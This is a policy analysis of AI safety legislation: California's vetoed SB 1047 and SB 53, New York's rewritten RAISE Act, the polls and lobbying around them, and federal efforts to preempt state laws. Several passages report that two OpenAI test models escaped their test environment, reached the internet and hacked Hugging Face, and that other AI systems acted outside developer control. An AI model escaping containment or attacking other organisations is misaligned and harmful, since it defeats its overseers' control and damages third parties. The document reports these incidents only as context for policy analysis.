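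Part of the objection still applied after the amendments. A developer still had to consider what people could do with a model after modifying it, and Brookings notes that someone can strip the safeguards from an open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that publishing a dangerous model was careless. That would have been a burden for Meta, though only for models that cost more than $100 million, and existing negligence law may already impose it. Supporters could reply that the bill was meant to discourage such releases.

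The claim that SB 1047 would regulate ordinary start-ups was false, because almost none spend $100 million on training one model. Midha argued that cheaper computing would soon bring small developers under the law, but it would do the opposite, since a training run that gets cheaper eventually falls below the $100 million threshold. Andreessen Horowitz more fairly pointed out that some of its start-ups had raised well over $100 million, and that the clause on fine-tuning set a threshold for computing power but not for cost. The final version added a cost threshold of $10 million. Start-ups that build on other companies' models could also have suffered if those companies had stopped publishing them.

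Y Combinator said that companies outside California would escape the law, giving others a reason to leave. Wiener replied that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. Andreessen Horowitz objected, with some justification, that the text did not say so. Even the final definition of a developer does not mention doing business in California, and courts usually presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so a judge might have had to settle the matter. The firm weakened its case by also arguing that the bill unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, which is hard to reconcile with a law that companies could escape by moving. The veto left the prediction of an exodus untested, but researchers at leading AI companies told The American Prospect that they did not believe it, and one called it "complete nonsense".

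The amendments met the specific objections about perjury, fine-tuning and shutdown, yet Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator still opposed the bill.

### Why the polls disagreed

Both sides commissioned or promoted polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, ran several. The question in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill and then gave arguments from supporters and opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll by Bold Decision. Rosenblatt (2024) reported that poll in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. AIPI then wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

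| Poll (2024) | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 | 62% | 25% |

The two August polls were less than a week apart and both used online samples of similar size, but support differed by 37 points. Bold Decision surveyed likely voters and AIPI surveyed voters in general, which could explain a few points at most. Differences between the polls' questions almost certainly explain the rest.

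Bold Decision first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. It then said that under SB 1047, "small startup companies" might be fined tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question did not mention safety tests, catastrophic harm or the $100 million threshold. Wiener said it described "a made-up bill". The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill's language on penalties, but those penalties applied to companies far larger than the ones in the question.

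AIPI's July wording was also tilted. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents accused them of "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound dismissive. The joint poll is a check on this because Ball helped choose its wording, and it found about the same level of support. But it also shows support shrinking as opponents get more room. After a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After a list of well-known people and groups on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. The lead therefore fell from 37 points on the first question to 26 and then 15, though the later questions asked whom people agreed with, so they are not exact repeats of the first.

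Bold Decision's 28% is a poor measure of what Californians thought of SB 1047, but a better guide to what an unanswered advertising campaign could do. Proposition 29's supporters faced roughly that kind of campaign in 2012. Even under those conditions, less than a majority opposed SB 1047.

AIPI's polls also suggest that the issue mattered little to voters. In July, 47% said a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, while 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that legislator and 16% said less likely. A third had no opinion on whether Newsom should sign.

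### Newsom's decision

By September the outcome depended on the governor. The legislature can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models by cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and lacked a basis in evidence about how AI was developing. He did not repeat the claims about jail, open-source models or companies leaving.

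Newsom's point about size has some force, because the bill let officials adjust the threshold for computing power but fixed the minimum cost at $100 million, adjusted for inflation. But it is an odd reason to reject the bill outright, since it implies that the law should have covered more developers. Wiener had added the cost threshold to exempt start-ups after they complained. No amendment could have satisfied both the investors who said the bill reached too many companies and a governor who said it reached too few. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A size threshold may matter less in a disclosure law than in one that creates liability, but he clearly did not consider it disqualifying.

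The bill's opponents lobbied Newsom through people he knew. The American Prospect reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday dinner in breach of the state's pandemic rules. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. The bill's supporters included Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Los Angeles Times and a large union, the Service Employees International Union.

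Little is known about the personal interests involved. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and many commentators expected him to run for president, which takes a great deal of money. No public record shows that a donor promised or threatened anything over SB 1047. Pelosi's 2023 disclosure showed that her household held between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the supporters' side, repeated speculation that her position was explained by these holdings, or by a rivalry between Wiener and Pelosi's daughter over Pelosi's House seat. Both explanations are guesses. Pelosi could have listened to AI companies simply because many of them have offices in San Francisco, which she represented.

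The simplest account of the veto is that Newsom had sincere doubts about the bill and little to lose by acting on them. He could also say he had addressed AI, since he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days.

### SB 53 and the expert panel

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a panel of experts to advise on the most advanced models. Its leaders included Li, who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the panel recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies disclose their safety practices and others can check them. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and public computing. On 9 July he rebuilt it around the panel's report, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Because Newsom had picked the experts, it was harder for him to object that the new bill lacked expert backing.

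SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and refrain from punishing employees who raise certain dangers. It omits SB 1047's requirement to build in a shutdown capability and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Fines are capped at $1 million. As Lapowsky explains in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, a company can still release a model that has failed the company's own safety tests.

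Amendments in the last weeks removed third-party audits, cut the fines and relaxed incident reporting, the San Francisco Public Press reports. For example, a company whose model parameters are stolen now has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that the amendments also narrowed the group of employees whom the law protects. Industry lobbyists had complained to Wiener about the early drafts, but the public cannot tell who asked for which change because officials declined to release the correspondence. Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill and then became the only major AI company to endorse it. OpenAI opposed it.

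SB 53 can reasonably be called a gain because it turned voluntary promises into legal duties and consists of the kind of process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend when evidence is limited. The opposing view is that it was a partial concession, like the 1963 test-ban treaty, that let politicians say they had dealt with AI safety. New York's governor gave this view some support when she had the state's stronger law rewritten to match SB 53.

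In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this itself. California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Wiener said Newsom should have kept to the original draft. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and it did not exclude models still in testing. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed.

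*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which fits what had just happened. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting, all of which resemble parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the recommendations were due on 16 November and that new Californian laws usually take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of the legislature agrees to bring them into force sooner.

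## New York's RAISE Act: a law rewritten after it passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, only after the sponsors agreed to replace nearly all of it with wording based on SB 53, California's disclosure law. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026.

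### How Hochul could reopen the text

Newsom could only sign SB 1047 or veto it. Two features of New York's procedure gave Hochul a third choice.

A New York governor can have months to act on a bill. A bill that passes in June may not formally reach the governor until December, and the ten days for a decision, not counting Sundays, begin only then. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, shows that the RAISE Act reached Hochul on 9 December. By then, trade groups that had failed to stop the bill in the legislature were lobbying her instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The delay also gave her the option of copying SB 53, a weaker law that Newsom had signed at the end of September, after New York's legislators voted.

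The other feature is the chapter amendment, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. The governor proposes changes to a bill that has already passed. If the sponsor and legislative leaders agree, the governor signs the original bill and they introduce a second bill with the changes. If they refuse, the governor can veto the original. The talks are private, so the public may not see the agreed text until the second bill appears.

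Hochul's mark-up replaced the whole RAISE Act with the text of California's SB 53, with minimal changes, Lapowsky reported, citing two people who had read it. One of them described the message as "Take it or leave it." Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law, and sources told Route Fifty that a veto looked likely (*Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations*, 2025). The two sides settled by 19 December.

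The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) shows that the second bill, which was meant to replace it, did not reach her until 20 March. The stronger original law seems to have been in force for eight days.

### What changed

The table compares the text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

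| Provision | Passed June 2025 | Signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with annual revenue above $500 million that train such models |
| Unsafe models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for events that only show an increased risk | Within 72 hours, but mostly only after death or injury |
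| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

Both versions apply to frontier models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train. The switch from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold matters for companies that rely on investors' money. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to be training large models without any revenue. Under the rewritten version, such a company must still publish basic facts about a new model and report critical incidents, but the attorney general can fine only companies above the revenue threshold.

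The original bill also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Lapowsky's sources said it would have covered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and that Hochul had let China "off the hook". The bill's text makes DeepSeek's coverage less certain, because a company that distilled models was covered only if it had also spent $100 million in total on training frontier models.

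The original act required safety plans that would reduce the risk appropriately if they worked, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce its release ban. The replacement drops the ban and requires large developers to publish a plan, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) points out that companies can choose their own methods and standards but must then keep to them. As in California, a company could therefore report a serious risk and release the model anyway.

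The reporting rule kept its 72-hour limit, but the list of reportable events shrank. Originally, a company had to report the theft of a model's parameters, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Now, as under SB 53, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury. A company must still report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

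The rewrite also delayed the law's start date, so it was not yet in force when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another company in July 2026. The original version would have taken effect in March, and its definition might have covered the incident.

The sponsors won some changes to Hochul's first proposal, which had allowed 15 days for reports and capped every fine at $1 million. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) adds that companies must now describe "in detail" how they handle risks, rather than their approach to them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers, will receive the reports and can require companies to publish more. The new text defines a disaster as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the original.

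Gounardes called the result the strongest such law in the country, while the San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from California's law match its text by about 95%. Both descriptions are fair, since California's was the only other law of its kind. The new office may be the most valuable gain because it can add disclosure rules without another vote, but it has no clear power to bring back the release ban.

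### The ads, texts and lobbying

The most active opponent was the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. City & State (2025) reported in June that the network was sending legislators a memo against the bill. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. One contract included "grassroots mobilization" through social media, petitions and community outreach.

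The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, which people saw more than 6 million times, and a similar sum on Facebook ads. Some of the Facebook ads came with a form letter to the governor's office, partly to show Hochul that voters objected. In the weeks before her deadline, the network texted New Yorkers that the act would destroy jobs. Gounardes mocked the texts in comments to the Public Press.

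The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a web page that asked readers to urge a veto, said that "every startup will eventually be covered", arguing that the $100 million threshold added up costs over a company's whole life and included all of its research. The threshold did add up costs over a company's life, but it counted only the computing for a model's final training run, and the bill applied only to companies that had trained a frontier model, which very few start-ups do. The page had a stronger case that the law would do little for children's safety, since the bill dealt with weapons and with crimes that AI systems commit by themselves.

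The AI Alliance raised a more substantial objection, arguing that the bill would block the release of open-source frontier models by making developers liable for uses they cannot control. Opponents of SB 1047 had made the same argument, which has some merit when applied to a release ban. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, also asked Hochul to veto the bill. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying money on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

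### Fundraisers on both sides

While the bill awaited her decision, Hochul was raising money for her November 2026 re-election campaign. She travelled to San Francisco to seek donations, with help from Ron Conway, a technology investor who opposed the bill, and Julie Samuels, who runs Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York City's technology companies. Tech:NYC wanted the bill to be more like California's law. Conway was also a principal backer of Leading the Future, a super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund.

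Supporters of the bill also raised money for Hochul. On 3 October Bores co-hosted a fundraiser at a Manhattan restaurant that drew AI experts and software engineers and brought in nearly $250,000. Dayen, who broke the story of the rewrite's links to donors for The American Prospect, reports that some unnamed people involved suspected Hochul had let the bill linger to collect donations from both sides. The long window for acting on the bill would have made that easy.

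Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations "have no impact on government decisions". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". This is a reasonable complaint about the phrase "unreasonable risk", which lobbyists had also called vague, but it does not explain why she cut the fines by 90% or delayed the law's start. She also said that the law set a "unified benchmark" with California while the federal government did nothing, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

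### Whether money decided it

The argument that money influenced the rewrite rests on timing and on who benefited. Soon after the technology groups' leaders raised money for her, Hochul proposed the text the groups wanted. By July 2026 Leading the Future said it supported the final law, although it had spent about $8 million opposing Bores's run for Congress, largely because he had pushed for a tougher version. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports both the support and the spending.

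Several facts count against the view that the outcome was simply bought. Hochul told Axios (2025) in early June, before the legislature voted, that she wanted to protect children but "not unnecessarily constrain what AI is all about". Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes the outcome as part of her long practice of steering between industry and progressive groups. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Hochul also signed the bill, although some groups had asked her to veto it.

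Fear of future spending is a more plausible motive for Hochul than gratitude for past donations. One of Lapowsky's sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Bores thought the super PAC's advertisement against him was "a message to the governor". But that advertisement appeared in the same week as Hochul's proposal, which her staff had presumably drafted earlier. The super PAC had made its plans to oppose Bores known in November, so the threat could still have reached her in time. Campaign finance records would not show such a threat, just as they would not show the promise that McConnell described in 1998.

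A wish to match California explains where the wording came from. Samuels argued that having the same rules in both states would create "a de facto national standard" (WRVO, *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York's AI bill*, 2025), and large developers would avoid the cost of two systems. But the industry was asking for this too, so the wish to match California hardly competes with industry pressure as an explanation. Matching also cannot have been Hochul's overriding aim, because she agreed to faster reports, higher fines for repeat violations and a new office, none of which California had. She did not give way on the release ban, the revenue threshold or reporting before harm, and the first two were among the opponents' main targets.

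The federal threat is a weaker explanation. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December, and Hochul had acknowledged that week that the threat was part of her decision. But Phillips-Robins and Singer note that an earlier leaked draft had named SB 53 as a burdensome law, so copying it was not an obvious way to stay safe. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, expected a federal lawsuit even against the softened version. If Hochul had mainly wanted to avoid a fight with Washington, a veto would have been a better way to do it.

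The sponsors accepted Hochul's changes because they judged that a veto would leave them with nothing until at least the next session. Gounardes told the Public Press that they would try again to fix what they had lost. Bores also stood to gain from a signed law he could show voters. The sponsors may have overestimated the danger of a veto. In October, people close to the bill had told Transformer that an outright veto was unlikely, and Hochul had reasons to avoid one because she presented herself as protecting New Yorkers where Washington would not. Still, the sponsors could not be sure. One of Lapowsky's sources thought that signing Hochul's first version would differ little from a veto, because the large developers already had to obey SB 53 in California.

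The evidence suggests that Hochul already leaned towards lighter rules, that SB 53 gave her a respectable way to get them, and that the industry's money and access made it easier for her to insist on them. No public evidence shows that she would have signed the original bill without the fundraisers.

### What the 84% figure measured

Supporters often said that 84% of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act. The figure comes from *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025), an article marked as sponsored content and written by the head of the firm that ran the survey. The firm interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025, and 8% were opposed. *NEW POLL* describes the bill in its supporters' terms, as a requirement to test for dangers such as attacks on the power grid, and reports no question that included opponents' arguments.

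The interviews also ended before the American Innovators Network's advertisements began. Support for SB 1047 was about 60% in the Californian polls that gave both sides' arguments. The Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* found that 43% of New Yorkers think AI's disadvantages are too great and 37% think its advantages outweigh them. Someone who likes AI can still want safety tests, so the two polls do not conflict, but 84% was probably the upper limit of support.

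Even a solid majority would have had trouble protecting the bill's text. Nearly two-thirds of Shelter's respondents said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act. After December, Hochul fit that description because she had signed a law with that name, and voters would have had to compare two definitions of a safety incident to see what the rewrite had removed. Public support probably made a veto politically riskier, since everyone would have noticed one. It did much less to discourage a rewrite done in private over ten days.

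The bill's supporters did little to draw attention to the difference. During the talks, Gounardes had publicly warned against caving in to the industry. After the deal, the sponsors announced "an enormous win" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), which did not mention that they had agreed to replace the text. They had good reason to claim credit, but few voters would then have known there was anything to object to.

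Some of the outside advocacy also defended the bill's reliance on transparency instead of its release ban, the one prescriptive rule that SB 53 lacked. In December the Tech Oversight Project (2025) organised a letter from parents who asked Hochul to sign. The letter said that the bill, like SB 53, relied "on transparency rather than prescriptive mandates". That description answered the charge of overregulation but left out the ban. A governor who accepted it could replace one bill with the other and believe she had given the parents most of what they wanted.

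## The federal effort to override state AI laws

Opponents of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act had to fight each bill in its own state, while hundreds more AI bills were pending in other states. Congress can end such fights with a single law that preempts the state ones. Technology companies and their allies in Washington asked Congress to do so twice in 2025 and failed both times. President Trump then tried to achieve part of this without Congress.

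### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* says that the clause went in with little public discussion. Microsoft and Meta treated it as their top priority, and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

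Senate Republicans were passing the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes clauses that do not affect the federal budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to money by requiring states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding for broadband and AI infrastructure to stop enforcing their AI laws. He then agreed on a softer version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee who had objected that the clause would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online. Under it, the ban would last five years and exempt some laws, including those that protect children online and people's control over their own image.

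Blackburn abandoned the deal during an all-night session. She and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed removing the whole clause, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that the measure had seemed likely to pass, and even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal collapsed.

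### Why the July coalition held

Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had come out against the moratorium, Inside Privacy reports. Obsolete reports that the opponents also included the House Freedom Caucus (a group of hard-right Republicans), the advocacy arm of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and more than 140 civil society groups. Most were not campaigning about catastrophic AI risk. Many were state officials defending powers they would have wanted to keep whatever they thought of AI.

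On the right, the message was opposition to Big Tech. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", AP reports. A Republican senator could repeat that without sounding like a Democrat or an AI safety campaigner. After the vote, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!", according to The Markup (2025).

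The coalition was also defending laws that already existed. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 laws the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on AI-generated deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' rules and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Washington State's carbon law had a similar advantage in 2024, when its opponents were asking for change.

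Cruz's concessions addressed Blackburn's complaints but gave little to attorneys general who enforced other kinds of law. His side also asked senators who worried about AI to give up state rules without offering federal ones to replace them.

Davis had texted Trump as well, advising him to stay neutral. But Trump's attitude probably did not decide the July vote, because Congress refused him again when he demanded preemption openly. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating new wording that they hoped to put in the annual defence bill. Sanders, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene objected, and party leaders dropped the proposal in early December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Steve Scalise,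 the House majority leader, said the effort was not over.

### A smaller circle of decision makers

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he told the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it thought too burdensome. States with "onerous" laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. California was the most exposed because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

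The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Those laws had held the July coalition together, so the promise gave many of its members less reason to fight. The promise did not cover laws on catastrophic risk.

The coalition's methods also worked less well against the executive branch. Forty attorneys general can worry a senator who answers to the same voters, but a federal commissioner is not elected. On 1 July 2026, exactly a year after the Senate vote, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal scheme. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties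 group, responds that neither the US president nor the commission has authority to cancel state laws. No court has settled the question.

Most states ignored the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, cites a privacy nonprofit's finding that legislators, some of them Republican, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a law that resembles California's but also requires independent audits.

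Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both went to court over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with bias in decisions such as hiring. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement built around giving people notice. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because the legislature had already postponed the act in 2025. In June, the Associated Press saw no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to sue, which seems to overlook this case.

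By October 2026 a handful of officials were deciding most federal AI policy. Trump had created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with four leaders. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first official meeting started a 120-day period for settling the government's approach. That period ends in February 2027. The chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Another leader, Scott Kupor, runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047 and the RAISE Act.

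Those officials disagree about oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as working behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. Sacks and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary who helps lead the task force, are wary of anything that slows development. In early December the task force told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Advocates could therefore gain from the smaller circle too, but only while officials who favour oversight kept the president's confidence. The industry's main commitment, a September accord that Trump called "morally binding", cannot be enforced in court.

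### Preemption in Congress at the end of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that paired federal rules for the most advanced models with a three-year bar on some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the bill did too little about the dangers. Leading members of both parties also attacked the bill.

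They introduced a fuller version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits, and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with transparency and incident reporting, and the Illinois law adds audits. The FRONTIER Act would have left in place general law, protections for minors, and rules for people who use AI systems. It resembled the 1965 bargain over cigarette labels, in which health advocates got a federal warning and states lost the power to go further.

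Trahan reversed that part in November. Her revised bill calls for "floor preemption", under which federal rules override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones standing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on advanced AI in early December that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. They call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift was probably due less to the coalition's earlier victory than to a summer of incidents in which AI systems acted outside their developers' control, including the hack of Hugging Face.

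None of the three bills is law. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and only one Republican backs any of the bills. Trump can also veto what Congress passes. A federal floor also leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

### The "patchwork" argument

Supporters of preemption mostly argue that companies cannot work under fifty different sets of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association made this case for the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The argument has some substance. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that nearly 100 state AI laws were in force in July 2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. A small firm that sells hiring software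 in thirty states could reasonably want one set of rules, and so could an advocate who wants safety teams to spend their time testing models rather than filling in forms for each state.

The argument is much weaker for laws on catastrophic risk. In July 2025 no state had one in force. A year later California, New York and Illinois had passed them, and New York had copied most of its text from California. The laws also apply mainly to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which can afford the lawyers. Counts like Reason's and Public Citizen's include these few laws alongside rules on deepfakes, robocalls and self-driving cars, so the total is a poor measure of what a developer of advanced models has to do.

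The moratorium would not have produced uniform rules either. States that did not want the broadband money could have kept regulating. Andrews, who covered the vote for a privacy professionals' association, reports that Blackburn's compromise exempted laws on children's online safety and people's images, and those laws could still have differed from state to state.

Advocates can test how much the complaint about inconsistent state laws matters to their opponents by offering a single national standard as strong as the best state law. A company troubled only by inconsistency should accept it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors offered a trade of this kind, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) shows that their summary presented it as a way to avoid a patchwork. Floor preemption, which lets states add to the federal rules, only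 partly meets the complaint. Its defenders have to argue that some inconsistency is worth accepting as protection against a federal law that is weak or that Congress fails to update.

### The race with China

The other main argument, made by Trump, Cruz and Sacks, is that rules will let China overtake the United States. Unlike the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, it applies to federal rules as much as to state ones. Opponents can therefore make both arguments consistently only until there is a serious federal bill, when they have to choose between them. Kupor told Curi in October that fixed legislation could have unintended consequences, and that "we need to win".

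Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot of the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, has spent heavily in support of overriding state AI laws. It planned to spend eight figures on advertising by spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Its organisers wanted federal rules instead of state ones and promised to expose "misinformation" from ideological groups. This type of nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so Build American AI comes close to being a front group, although its link to the super PAC is public.

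The group also paid social media influencers to carry its message, including warnings about Chinese AI. People are more likely to believe someone they like than an industry they distrust, which is also why tobacco companies put a doctor in a white coat on television. An influencer's followers are even less likely than television viewers to ask who paid. The payments are evidence of what the group thought would persuade people, but not that it did.

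Polls differ widely on how well the China argument works because they ask different questions. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, and 22% not too or not at all. That could be reported as 77% who care about leading or as fewer than half who care strongly. The question did not ask respondents to trade anything off against the lead.

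*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead, and more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, and most voters in that survey also supported keeping the lead and slowing China down. Voters therefore support both goals when asked about each separately, but most choose safety when they can have only one.

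A third poll, described by Jones (2026) in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, found more support for AI guardrails than for the view that leading China matters. It appears to compare support for separate statements, which is a weaker test than a forced choice because respondents can agree with both. A coalition of artists' organisations with a strong interest in copyright rules sponsored the poll.

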